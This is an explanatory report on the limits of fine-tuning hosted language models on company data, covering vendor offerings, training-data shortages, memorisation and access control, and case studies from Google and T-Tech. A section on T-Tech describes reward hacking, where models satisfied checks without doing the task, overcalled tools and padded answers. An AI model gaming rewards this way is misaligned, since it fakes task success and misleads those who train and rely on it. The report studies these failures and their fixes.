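A model with only two frozen weights, w₁ and w₂, shows why training requires access to weights it doesn't change. The model multiplies its input x by w₁ + ba, then multiplies the result by w₂. Let w₁ = 1, x = 3, a = 0.5 and b = 0, and let the correct output be 9. If w₂ is 2, the model outputs 6, and training should increase b. If w₂ is −2, the model outputs −6, and training should decrease b. The trainer therefore needs w₂ to determine which way to move b.

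A text interface returns neither x nor g and offers no way to insert BA into the model. In principle, one can estimate gradients without backpropagation by changing a parameter slightly and measuring the loss again, but each measurement requires running the model with the changed parameter, which the interface doesn't allow. Grey-box access would make the loss easier to measure, but it still wouldn't let users change the parameters.

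Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026), in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, call this the "fine-tuning bottleneck". To get around it, they trained a smaller model to write instructions for the frozen one. On Web of Lies, a logic task with fewer than 50 test questions, the frozen model's accuracy rose from 52.5% to 90.1%. Better instructions can improve a model's reasoning, but they don't add private facts to its weights.

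### How hosted fine-tuning works

In hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads training examples, such as requests to close an invoice, each paired with correct code that calls `settle()`. The vendor computes the gradients on its own machines, and the customer calls the tuned model through the same kind of interface as before.

Vendors do this in at least two ways. Amazon's Bedrock, a service that rents out models from several developers, used to offer fine-tuning of Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Bedrock made a separate copy of the model for each customer and trained that, according to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024). Google instead trains an adapter, a small set of added parameters like B and A. Google Cloud's documentation from December 2025 lists adapter sizes from 1 to 16, which apparently correspond to the rank. For the matrix above, that would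 mean training 8,192 to 131,072 numbers.

Small adapters are convenient for a vendor with many customers. If a model has 128 matrices of this size, a rank-8 adapter for all of them contains 8.4 million numbers and takes up about 17 megabytes at two bytes per number, while the matrices take up 4.3 gigabytes. Google Cloud notes that full fine-tuning needs more computing resources both to train and to serve the model.

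Supervised fine-tuning uses the customer's examples of good answers, preference tuning uses human judgements of answers, and reinforcement fine-tuning uses a grader, supplied by the customer, that scores the model's attempts. Google accepts graders written in Python, so the company with the ledger library could write one that looks up every method the model's code calls. That grader would penalise `markPaid()` without anyone having to write the correct program.

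The vendor hosts the tuned model and sets the terms of its use. In the same documentation, Google excluded supervised fine-tuning from its service-level guarantees. Tuned Gemini 3 models also use up a customer's reserved capacity faster than the original models, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

### What vendors offered in December 2026

The vendors' pages are inconsistent in places about which models customers can still tune, mostly because lists of supported models can include models that have since been retired. The table accounts for retirement dates.

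| Vendor | What customers can tune | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Older models, and only for organisations that already use tuned ones | Closed to new customers on 7 May 2026; new jobs end on 6 January 2027; GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their tuned versions shut down on 14 January 2027 |
| Google | Several Gemini 3 models, up to Gemini 3.8 Flash | Tuning of 3.8 Flash generally available since 20 November 2026; no tuning of Gemini 4 announced by 23 November |
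| Microsoft | GPT-5, by reinforcement fine-tuning and with approval; older OpenAI models for existing customers | GPT-5 tuning announced in May 2026; tuned versions of the older models run until October 2027 |
| Anthropic | No current Claude model | Claude 3 Haiku closed to new jobs on 10 March 2026; retired on 10 September in the region that offered tuning |
| Amazon | Its own Nova models, with deeper training through Nova Forge | Nova Forge generally available since 2 December 2025 |

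OpenAI closed its service in stages. By May, customers could fine-tune only GPT-4.1 models with supervised examples and o4-mini with reinforcement learning, as a developer notes in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's forum. On 2 July 2026 OpenAI also excluded organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. A customer who trains GPT-4.1 on the final day will have about a week to use the result before the model shuts down. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a shutdown date by arrangement with its sales team.

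Google has moved in the other direction. It released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026 and made supervised tuning of it generally available five months later. It did the same for Gemini 3.8 Flash only eleven weeks after releasing that model on 2 September. By then, Google had also released four general-purpose Gemini 4 models (Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon), but its release notes record no tuning for any of them. The newest tunable model is therefore a generation behind, though in late November it was still the default in CodeMender, Google's own agent for finding and fixing security flaws in code.

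Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, describes reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 as in "gated" general availability. GPT-5 is the most capable OpenAI model in the table, but it dates from August 2025, and OpenAI plans to remove it from its own API on 11 December 2026. As of June 2026, Microsoft planned to keep the base model until 6 February 2027. Customers who already tune GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or o4-mini on Microsoft's cloud can start new jobs until at least April 2027. For its other customers, training on those models was due to end when the base models retired in October 2026.

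Customers can no longer start fine-tuning any Claude model on Amazon Bedrock. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, as of July 2026, lists Claude 3 Haiku as the only Claude model that customers can fine-tune. But under AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs once a model enters the "Legacy" stage before retirement, and Claude 3 Haiku entered that stage on 10 March. According to AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku*, requests have failed since 10 September in Oregon, the only region that offered tuning. The same Legacy rule prevents new fine-tuning jobs on every Llama model on the list. Of the twelve language models listed, only Amazon's four Nova models remain open to new jobs.

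Amazon now goes further than the other vendors in the table. AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025) describes a service that lets customers start from early checkpoints, copies of the weights saved partway through training, rather than from a finished assistant as in ordinary fine-tuning. Customers can then mix their own data with data Amazon has selected, which is meant to reduce the risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses general abilities as it learns new material. AWS says this often happens when pretraining continues on a company's data alone. Access costs $100,000 a year, according to *Amazon Steps Forward*.

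### Tuned models retire with their base models

Fine-tuning adjusts one particular set of weights, so a company can use the result only while the vendor keeps running that base model. The company cannot move its adapter to the successor. If the new model's matrices have a different shape, BA cannot be added to W. Even if the shapes match, training fitted B and A to the old model's x and g, and the company has no reason to expect the same adjustment to suit the new model.

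The company can keep its training examples, grader and tests, but it has to train again on a new base model, compare the result with the old one and look for new mistakes. It can do this only if the vendor offers a successor that can be fine-tuned. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4.1, but said it would add no new models to its fine-tuning platform while winding it down, according to *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026).

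tianpan.co's *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* (2026) compares a tuned model to a fork, a private copy of someone else's software that a company has modified. Each new release of the original means more work to keep the modifications up to date. The comparison is useful, but hosted fine-tuning is worse in two ways. A programmer can often apply an old modification to new code and fix the few lines that conflict, while an adapter has to be trained again from the data. And a company can keep running an old fork for years, whereas a hosted model stops when the vendor retires it.

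Claude 3 Haiku is one example of how long a tuned model lasts. Bedrock made its fine-tuning generally available on 1 November 2024. Customers could start new jobs for about sixteen months and use the tuned models for another six. Bedrock's rules allow shorter periods. For models launched before 7 September 2026, Amazon promises at least twelve months of availability, including at least six in the Legacy stage. A model that got only these minimums would accept new fine-tuning jobs for at most six months.

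Retirement dates also differ by vendor. A tuned GPT-4o stops working at OpenAI on 14 January 2027, but Microsoft's schedule keeps tuned versions running until 1 October 2027. OpenAI customers can't move their existing tuned models to Microsoft to take advantage of the later date. In February 2026, Microsoft invited them on its Foundry blog to bring their training data and tune the model again (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). The deadline for new customers was 31 March, before OpenAI announced its withdrawal.

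These dates make it hard to plan. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a customer with a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro in production asked in April 2026 what to do, because Google had scheduled the model to shut down on 17 June and no Gemini 3 model could yet be tuned. But on 30 November, Google Cloud's *Google models* still listed Gemini 2.5 Pro as generally available. Google has since opened several Flash and Flash-Lite models to tuning, but its release notes include no such announcement for a Gemini 3 Pro model, so a customer who wanted to stay with the Pro line would still have no successor to tune.

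Changes to the private code are a second reason to retrain. A company with a stable library would retrain mostly because of the vendor's releases, while one that renames its methods every few months would also have to retrain to keep up with its own code.

### Why vendors withdraw or keep the service

As recently as 2025, OpenAI recommended fine-tuning to businesses, comparing it to having a suit tailored. In an email quoted by Sawers, the company announced that it was withdrawing fine-tuning and said newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats. It added that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster" and that fewer customers have uses that require fine-tuning.

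This is a plausible reason to stop fine-tuning a model to produce a particular format. It applies to private code only if the company can find the right facts and put them in the prompt. Demand may also have fallen because the self-serve platform, by May 2026, offered only models that OpenAI had already superseded. Some customers may have left because they wanted a newer model rather than because they no longer needed training.

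Some developers suspect that OpenAI wanted to save money or computing capacity. One suggests the money motive in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, another forum thread, but neither thread offers evidence. Capacity does matter to vendors in general. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says that the company retires models to make room for new releases. The company acknowledges that customers who value a particular model have to migrate, and it hopes to make old models available again at some point. It has promised to preserve the weights, but that does not keep a customer's tuned model running in the meantime.

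Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), which introduced tuning for the model, lists interactions with custom APIs among the tasks that training could improve. Its reported experiment was on a different task, moderating comments on internet forums, where tuning raised classification accuracy from 81.5% to 99.6% and reduced the text processed per query by 85%. Sorting comments into fixed categories is very different from recalling thousands of method names, so the result provides little evidence of how well tuning would work on private code.

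The vendors that have kept fine-tuning cite demand and tasks that are hard to put into words. Microsoft said in a February post that hundreds of customers had run trillions of tokens through tuned GPT-4o models. It has since extended the dates in that post by about six months. Google recommends tuning for behaviour that is difficult to describe in a prompt, for answers that are too inconsistent, and for shortening prompts that would otherwise need many examples. Google's documentation says, and OpenAI largely agrees, that the original model works well when a prompt can define the task clearly and gets consistent results.

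Amazon argues that customising a finished proprietary model teaches it a company's material only superficially, that training an open-weight model without its original data risks damaging its basic abilities, and that building a model from scratch is enormously expensive. All three claims favour the product Amazon is selling, and experiments are needed to show whether deeper training makes a model remember facts more reliably.

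### How far "infeasible" is accurate

A company that has committed to Claude cannot fine-tune it for now unless it can negotiate a private arrangement. The same seems to be true of Gemini 4, and of OpenAI's current models through OpenAI's own API. Spending more on LoRA does not change this, because the obstacle is access to the weights.

A company that is free to choose another model can find one to fine-tune. Any Google Cloud customer can apply ordinary supervised tuning to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was three months old in December 2026. Some of Microsoft's customers can train GPT-5. Nova Forge offers deeper access to companies that can afford the subscription, and a company that runs an open-weight model itself can train it without asking a vendor.

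The restriction mostly affects the choice of model, because a company can usually fine-tune a capable model but often not the strongest one it could rent. It has to compare a tuned model, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, with a newer frozen one, such as Gemini 4 Carbon, that has the library's documentation in its context. The tuned model would need to outperform the frozen one by enough to justify the cost of training it again when Google retires its base model. The company can measure the difference by running the earlier test on both models, with 200 calls removed from its own code.

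## Obstacles to fine-tuning: training data

A company that has found a model it can train also needs training data. The ledger library comes with source code and a manual, but most kinds of fine-tuning require worked examples, and few companies keep a set of examples they know to be correct.

### What each kind of training needs

| Kind of training | What the company supplies | For the ledger library |
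|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Requests, each with a correct answer | "The customer has paid, close the invoice", with code that calls `invoice.settle()` |
| Preference tuning | Requests, each with a better and a worse answer | The same request, with `invoice.settle()` marked as better than `invoice.markPaid()` |
| Reinforcement fine-tuning | Requests, and a grader that can score any answer | The same request, and a program that runs the model's code and checks that the invoice is closed |
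| Continued pretraining | A large body of plain text | The library's source files and manual |

Continued pretraining extends the first stage of training, so nobody has to write answers, but it needs a lot of text. *Fine Tuning LLMs for Enterprise* (Mathav Raj J, Kushala VM and colleagues, 2024) describes a private repository at the IT company HCLTech that had 13,807 Java functions and came to 16 megabytes. That is probably four or five million tokens, whereas general models learn from trillions.

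Preference tuning can draw on everyday feedback. Google Cloud's *Prepare preference tuning data for Gemini models* lists thumbs up or down, comparisons between two answers, and scores. But users may approve a wrong answer if they don't know enough to spot the error. For example, the finance manager who asked for active customers and received the sales team's 5,000 might well have clicked thumbs up.

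Reinforcement fine-tuning can start with between several dozen and a few hundred examples, according to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide to the service the company is closing. OpenAI warns that the technique can't help a model that never succeeds at the task, because training works by making successful attempts more likely. If a model has a one-in-eight chance of writing `settle()`, eight attempts will include at least one success about 66% of the time. If the method were named `clr2()` instead, the model might never write it, and the grader would have no successful attempt to reward.

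Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. Google Cloud's *Prepare supervised fine-tuning data for Gemini models* suggests starting with 100 and says quality matters far more than quantity. These numbers are for adapting a model to a task or subject area, not for teaching it a company's facts.

*Transforming the Voice of the Customer* (2025) trained a model to extract statements of customers' needs from source text. The model improved as the training set grew from 75 to 600 examples, then levelled off. Examples from four product categories worked as well as examples from all ten, so the model had apparently learned a skill that carried over between products. Learning some method names helps much less with others. If the ledger library has 1,000 methods, 500 examples that each showed a different one would leave half of them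 unseen, and the model would have to guess the rest from the company's naming habits.

### From documentation to training pairs

Suppose the manual's entry for `settle()` reads "Records payment and closes the invoice." To turn this into a training pair, someone has to write a request that an engineer might send and the code that answers it. One pair won't be enough, because engineers will also ask about partial payments and invoices that are already closed. The manual covers neither case, so whoever writes those pairs has to read the source code or ask the team that maintains the library.

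Five pairs for each of 1,000 methods makes 5,000 pairs. If each pair takes ten minutes to write and check, which is a guess, the job takes about 830 hours, or 21 working weeks for one engineer who knows the library well. Even at five minutes each, it would occupy that engineer for more than two months.

Software can do some of the checking. A compiler or a test will catch `markPaid()`, so code is easier to check than most company knowledge. But an engineer's test can't establish whether a query applies the right definition of an overdue invoice, so somebody in finance has to check those pairs.

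Training examples take less work to collect from the repository's history, which already pairs code changes with descriptions. But many of those descriptions are too short to serve as requests, and older code may call methods the company has since renamed.

### Why companies lack good examples

Google advises customers to make training examples match the requests the model will receive in use, including their format. The best source of realistic requests is therefore the log of employees' past requests. But an engineer investigating a billing fault may have pasted in a customer's name and payment history, which the company may have no right to train on. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of people who build AI agents, found that 69% of the deployed agents retrieved confidential data.

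Logs also rarely record whether an answer was right. Coding is a partial exception because compilers and tests give quick results. Pan and colleagues studied 20 deployments through interviews. In one, the developers of an agent that worked on insurance approvals learned of its mistakes only through later consequences, such as financial losses or delays for patients.

Company documents aren't safe training data, because they contradict each other and go out of date. In *Large Language Models for Analyzing Enterprise Architecture Debt in Unstructured Documentation*, Pagels, Hacks and Bemthuis (2026) tried to automatically detect known faults, including contradictory rules and missing documentation. An administrator can delete an obsolete policy from a document store in a minute, but removing it from a tuned model usually means retraining.

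The people who could resolve the contradictions are usually busy. Pan and colleagues report that two teams spent months collecting and labelling data just to test their agents.

### How common the shortage is

*Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 144 people who work on language technology. Of these, 138 had at some point lacked labelled data, and 94% of that group agreed that the shortage was still a limiting factor. The sample probably overstates the problem, because most respondents were academics and the researchers had emailed 601 people who had published on active learning, a technique for getting by with fewer labels.

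In *Exploring the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Software Development* (2025), 32.8% of the IT professionals surveyed named insufficient data as a barrier. The question was about generative AI in general, so the figure is weak evidence about fine-tuning.

Pan and colleagues' interviews are more useful because they cover what teams did with systems in actual use. Fourteen of the 20 teams did no fine-tuning. Their main objections were the work involved and the need to retrain whenever the base model changed, and two teams said that existing models already met their needs. Three teams fine-tuned models only for clients that had suitable training data and where the cost made sense. The interviews took place in 2025, mostly with companies in the Americas, and 20 teams are too few to give a reliable percentage. They suggest that a shortage of data is a real obstacle but often not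 the deciding one.

### Letting a model write the examples

A model can write the training data, and vendors such as Anthropic already train on generated text. A company could put the ledger manual in a model's context, ask for 5,000 pairs and discard any whose code fails to run. If an engineer then spent two minutes checking each remaining pair, the job would take at most 170 hours instead of 830.

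This depends on giving the model the right facts first. Without the manual, it would write `markPaid()` in the examples too, and training would reinforce the invented name. Even when given the source code, a model can describe it badly. Mathav Raj J and colleagues had a model summarise each private function and used the summary as the request. They also condensed a 66-page user guide into 33 rows of data and had a model write questions about its passages. They judged the trained models' answers by hand and still found traces of hallucination.

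In one of their code examples, the description specifies a query on a table of test cases, but the function paired with it reads a different table, which links defects to test cases, and keeps only the rows with status R. The description and the code each look reasonable, and the code may run without errors, so a checker will notice the mismatch only by comparing the two.

*A Survey on Efficient Large Language Model Training* (2025) names two limits of synthetic data: the general-purpose models that generate it may miss specialised knowledge, and researchers have no standard way to measure its quality. Of the 138 practitioners who answered Romberg and colleagues' survey in the winter of 2024–25, only 30% saw generated data as a viable solution for their own tasks. Models have improved a great deal since then.

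Pagels and colleagues used synthetic data because real company documents were confidential. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion weights on 960 constructed examples of 12 documentation faults, then tested it on 30 business documents written by another model. The tuned model reported an average of 10.5 of the 12 faults per document. Its precision, the share of reported faults that were real, was 0.26. A custom version of ChatGPT, which was given the same examples as uploaded files but not trained on them, reached 0.88. Because ChatGPT is a much larger model, the comparison can't establish whether the synthetic examples were at fault. Still, it shows that a company may get more from its examples by giving them to a strong frozen model than by training a weak one on them.

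Generated examples look most promising for code, where the manual contains the facts and tests can filter out many of the mistakes. But a model that can write a correct example with the manual in its context can usually answer the engineer's question the same way. Training on those examples might make later requests shorter or answers more consistent, though it adds no facts beyond those in the manual.

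### Who may see what the model has learned

Access permissions are a separate obstacle, and having plenty of data can make it worse. A document store can check a user's identity before it releases a file, but according to *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), a model has no built-in way to tell who is asking. A model fine-tuned on personnel files could therefore reveal a salary band to any employee who uses it.

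Retrieval is safe only if its software checks that everyone involved is allowed to see the documents it retrieves. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that drafts Alice's reply to Bob. If it searches everything Alice can read, it may put a document in the reply that Bob isn't allowed to see.

How readily a model repeats its training data depends on the model and the data. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data, then gave the trained models the text that came just before each one. With Gemma 2 2B, they recovered none of 50 items that appeared once, 36% when the same items appeared five times, and 90% when they appeared ten times. With Gemma 3 1B, they recovered only 7.7% of items that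 appeared 20 times and 61.7% of those that appeared 50 times.

Repeating a method name such as `settle()` across many training examples should help a company's model recall it, but if those examples also repeat a client's email address, the model may learn that too.

Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found a weaker link between repetition and leakage. They trained models on German hospital reports in which names appeared in the input but not in the follow-up plans the models had to write. How often a name occurred explained less than 24% of the variation in how often one model reproduced it. The link may be weaker because Noor and colleagues trained their models to output the private details. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues also found that fine-tuning often increased leakage in smaller models, but did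 not consistently do so in those with 8 to 12 billion weights. Neither experiment included a model close to the size of those that companies rent.

Differentially private training is a technical defence that limits how far any single example can move the weights and adds random noise. In Noor and colleagues' main tests, it reduced successful extractions to zero in 9,600 attempts. It also lowered accuracy on a test of logical inference, from 78.8% to 47.4% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 86.5% to 73.8% for Gemma 2 2B. Bhatt and colleagues add that the standard method protects individual records but offers much less protection to a policy that runs through fifty related documents.

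Bhatt and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which a person may use a tuned model only if that person may read every document in its training data. They work at Microsoft, which sells a tuning product built on this rule, but the rule is easy to defend because it doesn't depend on how well the model avoids revealing its training data. It can force a company to choose between training on more documents and serving more users. Suppose 200 engineers can read 1,000 files, and only 20 of them can also read another 300 files about fraud checks. The company can train on the 1,000 files and serve all 200 engineers, or train on all 1,300 and serve 20. To choose, Bhatt and colleagues multiply documents by users, which gives 200,000 for the first model and 26,000 for the second. This favors the first model, which is not trained on the fraud-check files.

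The company could instead train a separate adapter for each group. According to *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), that approach scales poorly when permissions change. An engineer who joins the fraud team needs a different adapter, and if a file becomes restricted, the company may have to retrain every adapter trained on it.

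These restrictions may not matter for the ledger library itself. If every engineer can already read the repository, a model trained on it reveals nothing new to them, provided the files contain no passwords or customer records. The restrictions matter more for client data and confidential business rules, which a general model is also least able to predict.

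## The opposing case: companies that train their own models

Two engineering papers from 2026 describe companies that overcame the obstacles of access and data. Google trained its own Gemini model on about a trillion tokens of internal engineering data. T-Tech, a Russian company, trained an open-weight model that now serves more than 200 of its internal applications. Neither company relied on engineers to write thousands of examples by hand.

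### Gemini for Google

Google keeps billions of lines of code in one repository, much of it built on libraries that exist nowhere else. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company adapted Gemini to this code to create Gemini for Google.

Most of the training data was a by-product of ordinary work. When a reviewer comments on a piece of code and its author revises it, Google's review tool records the old code and the comment, which serve as a request, and the new code, which serves as the answer. Google's code editor also saves snapshots as engineers work. If the code fails to build at one snapshot and builds at a later one, the edits in between are an example of how to fix that error. These records provided millions of examples without manual labelling. At the company with the ledger library, an engineer who wrote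 `markPaid()`, got an error and changed it to `settle()` would have created a training example.

Kini and colleagues give an illustrative data mixture of 25% code, 23% timelines of engineers' activity, 22% problems paired with their fixes and 20% code changes. Documentation and other written knowledge make up only 5%, and logs and performance data make up the other 5%.

Google trained the model in two stages. It first took a checkpoint from late in Gemini's pretraining and continued training it on internal data mixed with some of the original pretraining data. Google updated all the weights because the researchers judged that LoRA lacked the capacity to absorb a trillion tokens. It then applied Gemini's usual post-training, adding human-reviewed internal examples such as logged requests for code edits and questions paired with good answers.

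Kini and colleagues report each test score as a ratio to Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, so a value above 1 means Gemini for Google did better.

| Test | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Google's internal software engineering tasks | 1.05 |
| Google's internal code transformations | 1.04 |
| SWE-bench Verified (public software repairs) | 1.05 |
| Aider (public code editing), search-and-replace format | 1.13 |
| Aider, unified diff format | 0.94 |
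| IMO AnswerBench (competition mathematics) | 0.94 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.84 |

The model improved no more on Google's own tasks than on the public SWE-bench benchmark. If the training had helped mainly by teaching the model private code, it would probably have improved more on Google's tasks.

The effects on developers were larger. In September 2025, Google randomly assigned 29,000 developers to one of the two models without telling them which, and compared the results over seven working days. Most used the model as a coding agent that planned, edited several files and corrected itself using test results. With Gemini for Google, the average number of iterations per turn fell by 23%, and developers accepted 4.5% more of the suggested blocks of code. They also submitted 11 to 14% more changes made with the agent. The share of accepted code that remained in the final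 submission rose by 17% in relative terms, which would raise a share of 50% to about 58%.

This is the best evidence here that training on private code can improve real work, but it has two weaknesses. First, some of the difference may come from habits developers had formed with Gemini for Google. Those who got ordinary Gemini had evidently been using Gemini for Google already, because they complained that quality had dropped, and some looked for ways out of the experiment to get it back. Second, Kini and colleagues left a comparison with retrieval outside the scope of their article, so the experiment can't establish whether putting more effort into finding the right documents for ordinary Gemini would have closed the gap.

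Google has also used the model for large migrations, including one that moved 5,359 test files to a newer framework in three months. Engineers committed about 87% of the generated code unchanged. These projects show that the model is useful, but they had no comparison group using ordinary Gemini.

### Forgetting, and how far Google can represent others

Google first tried training the finished pretrained model further, but the model lost much of what it had learned. The next table shows the share of problems each version solved on its first attempt.

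| | Data science | Code from descriptions | Competitive programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 45.8% | 74.6% | 16.6% |
| Training continued from the finished pretrained model | 11.9% | 36.3% | 1.3% |
| Earlier checkpoint, with original data mixed in | 39.0% | 70.3% | 12.0% |

Starting from an earlier checkpoint and mixing in original data recovered most of the loss, but the competitive programming score was still more than a quarter below Gemini's.

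Google also had trouble with the model's architecture. Gemini is a mixture of experts, so a router sends each token through only some of the model's sub-networks. Google's internal data was so uniform that the router overloaded a few of them and the model skipped many tokens. Scores stopped improving about 45% of the way through training, and the researchers had to change the routing. Separately, a dataset of step-by-step reasoning added to improve the model made it worse at calling tools.

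Kini and colleagues are only partly right that other organisations can apply their method to any capable model they can get. A company with an open-weight model can change the routing, but it usually can't obtain the early checkpoints or the original pretraining data that limited the forgetting. Amazon is an exception, as it sells access to both for its own models. Few companies could match Google's amount of data either. Google's dataset is about 200,000 times larger than HCLTech's private repository, which has four or five million tokens.

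Google's result is therefore weak evidence of how much an ordinary company would gain from training. Google's way of collecting data is much easier to copy, since any company that records code reviews and failed builds can turn them into training examples.

### One model for more than 200 applications

T-Tech is closer to an ordinary company in that it started with somebody else's model. Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues explain in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) that the company has to keep its data on its own machines. Its teams had each chosen a different open-weight model, and running them took up a growing share of its limited supply of chips. T-Tech wanted to replace as many of these models as possible with one. It chose Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion weights, and ran it without written reasoning to save time and money.

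To decide what to improve, annotators sorted a sample of 2,500 responses by their main failure. Ignored instructions and wrong formats made up 37.9%, misclassified items 36.0% and errors of knowledge 19.0%. Tsymboi and colleagues concentrated on training the model to follow instructions, call tools and handle the company's usual mix of requests. They did not train specifically against the knowledge errors, which they thought depended mostly on the model's size and its ability to retain long contexts.

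They first fine-tuned the model on examples of all three. They then trained three copies by reinforcement learning, each with a different reward, producing what they call experts (whole models, unlike the sub-networks in Gemini). Finally, they merged the experts' weights into one model using SLERP, a form of interpolation that follows an arc rather than a straight line.

Training one model on all the rewards together worked worse because the rewards interfered with each other. In a trial with a smaller model, joint training on instructions and tools raised the instruction score from 0.731 to 0.801 but lowered the English tool-calling score from 61.2 to 54.5. At full size, the best joint run roughly matched the merged model but needed 1.7 times the training budget of the other joint runs.

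### Three reward-hacking failures

Reward hacking occurs when a model learns to earn a high reward without doing the task well. It happened with all three experts.

For the instruction expert, programs checked whether each response obeyed rules about things like format and length. One request asked a statistics question and required the first letters of the lines to spell "EXAMPLE". The model wrote only those seven letters, one per line, which followed the spelling rule but didn't answer the question. Tsymboi and colleagues fixed this by adding a reward model, which scores the quality of answers. A response that passed the check earned an extra point if its quality beat the average of eight answers from a much larger model, and lost half a point if it didn't.

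The tool-calling expert learned to call a tool whenever it was in doubt, because of the same incentive to guess described in the second explanation. The researchers kept the reward but removed the right tool from the list in some examples and made a refusal the correct response. In one comparison, this raised the share of cases in which the model correctly made no call from 78.3% to 88.5%. Yin and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning on tool use made models invent tools, so it is encouraging that a small change in the examples can reduce unwarranted calls.

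The general expert was trained with a reward model that gave higher scores to long answers, and it started adding its own questions to its responses and answering them. Tsymboi and colleagues penalised answers that were too long compared with the larger model's, and strengthened the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

The merged model scored 69.6 on a comparison test built from T-Tech's own requests. The original Qwen3-32B scored 59.5, and Qwen3-235B, about seven times larger, scored 65.8. Qwen3-235B also costs 2.8 to 3.9 times as much per token as the merged model. Six months after its introduction, the merged model handled 116 million requests a month, half of the traffic on T-Tech's platform. A few teams switched back because they needed agents more capable than a model of this size could support.

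### Whether private data is indispensable

T-Tech also released a version trained with the same recipe but without internal data. It performed almost as well as the one the company uses.

| Test | Original Qwen3-32B | Trained without internal data | Trained with internal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house comparison test | 59.5 | 66.8 | 69.6 |
| In-house instructions | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| In-house tool calls | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
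| Public instructions (Russian) | 0.770 | 0.807 | 0.799 |
| Public tool calls (Russian) | 54.0 | 66.8 | 66.0 |

On the public tests in the table, the version without internal data did slightly better. On the in-house comparison test, internal data accounted for less than three points of a ten-point improvement. That difference is uncertain because a language model judged the answers. When Tsymboi and colleagues rescored the answers with three other judges, the advantage of internal data ranged from 0.1 to 3.6 points.

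This is good evidence that training can help a company without a large set of private examples, but much weaker evidence that training can teach a model private facts. T-Tech's internal data consisted of requests from its logs, and the training answers came from Qwen3-235B, which had no information about T-Tech beyond what the requests contained. The data could therefore teach the smaller model what employees ask for, but few facts about the company that weren't in the requests. More than half of the traffic was classification, where the request normally includes the text to classify.

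Private data also influenced both versions indirectly, because the researchers found the weaknesses by studying the company's logs and measured progress with tests made from those logs.

T-Tech's recipe might teach a model to follow the ledger library's manual more carefully, or to decline when no method fits, but it would not give the model the name `settle()`. Models seem able to learn skills without private data but to need it for private facts.

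### Hallucination in the two studies

Neither study measured hallucination directly. The closest evidence from Google is a remark that ordinary Gemini needed significantly more turns to get internal build rules and imports right. Either invented imports or real ones in the wrong place would cause this. Code survival is also an ambiguous measure, because developers delete working code they dislike as well as calls to functions that don't exist.

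T-Tech's in-house test of tool calls can miss hallucinations. If an argument is free text, the test checks only that the model filled it in, so plausible but false content passes. The test also checks whether calls fit the tool's schema, and 99% of the original Qwen3-32B's calls already did, so made-up parameters were probably rare before any further training, as expected when the tool's definition is in the context.

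A test called SmartSearch comes closer. An agent answers questions from T-Tech's internal wiki, and judges calculate the share of its claims supported by a citation. Training raised this share only from 75.4% to 77.8%, while Qwen3-235B scored 85.2%. A true claim without a citation counts against the model, so the remaining 22.2% is not a hallucination rate. Still, training that greatly improved instruction following had little effect on how often the model supported its claims with citations.

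### The gap between open-weight and closed models

A company without its own model can copy T-Tech's approach by downloading an open-weight one. The quality it gives up depends on the gap between open-weight and closed models, which was fairly small in December 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the score of today's best open-weight model. The scores come from an Artificial Analysis index that puts older and newer models on a common scale.

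On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led overall with a score of 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private. Using a different index, the research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months from January 2026 onward.

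These lags apply to the largest open-weight models, which few companies could train. Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). That is almost 90 times as many as Qwen3-32B. At one byte per weight, holding the model would take 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, whereas T-Tech can run a copy of its model on a single chip. For a company with T-Tech's budget, the relevant lag is between the best closed model and the best model it can afford to train and run. That lag is probably well over three months.

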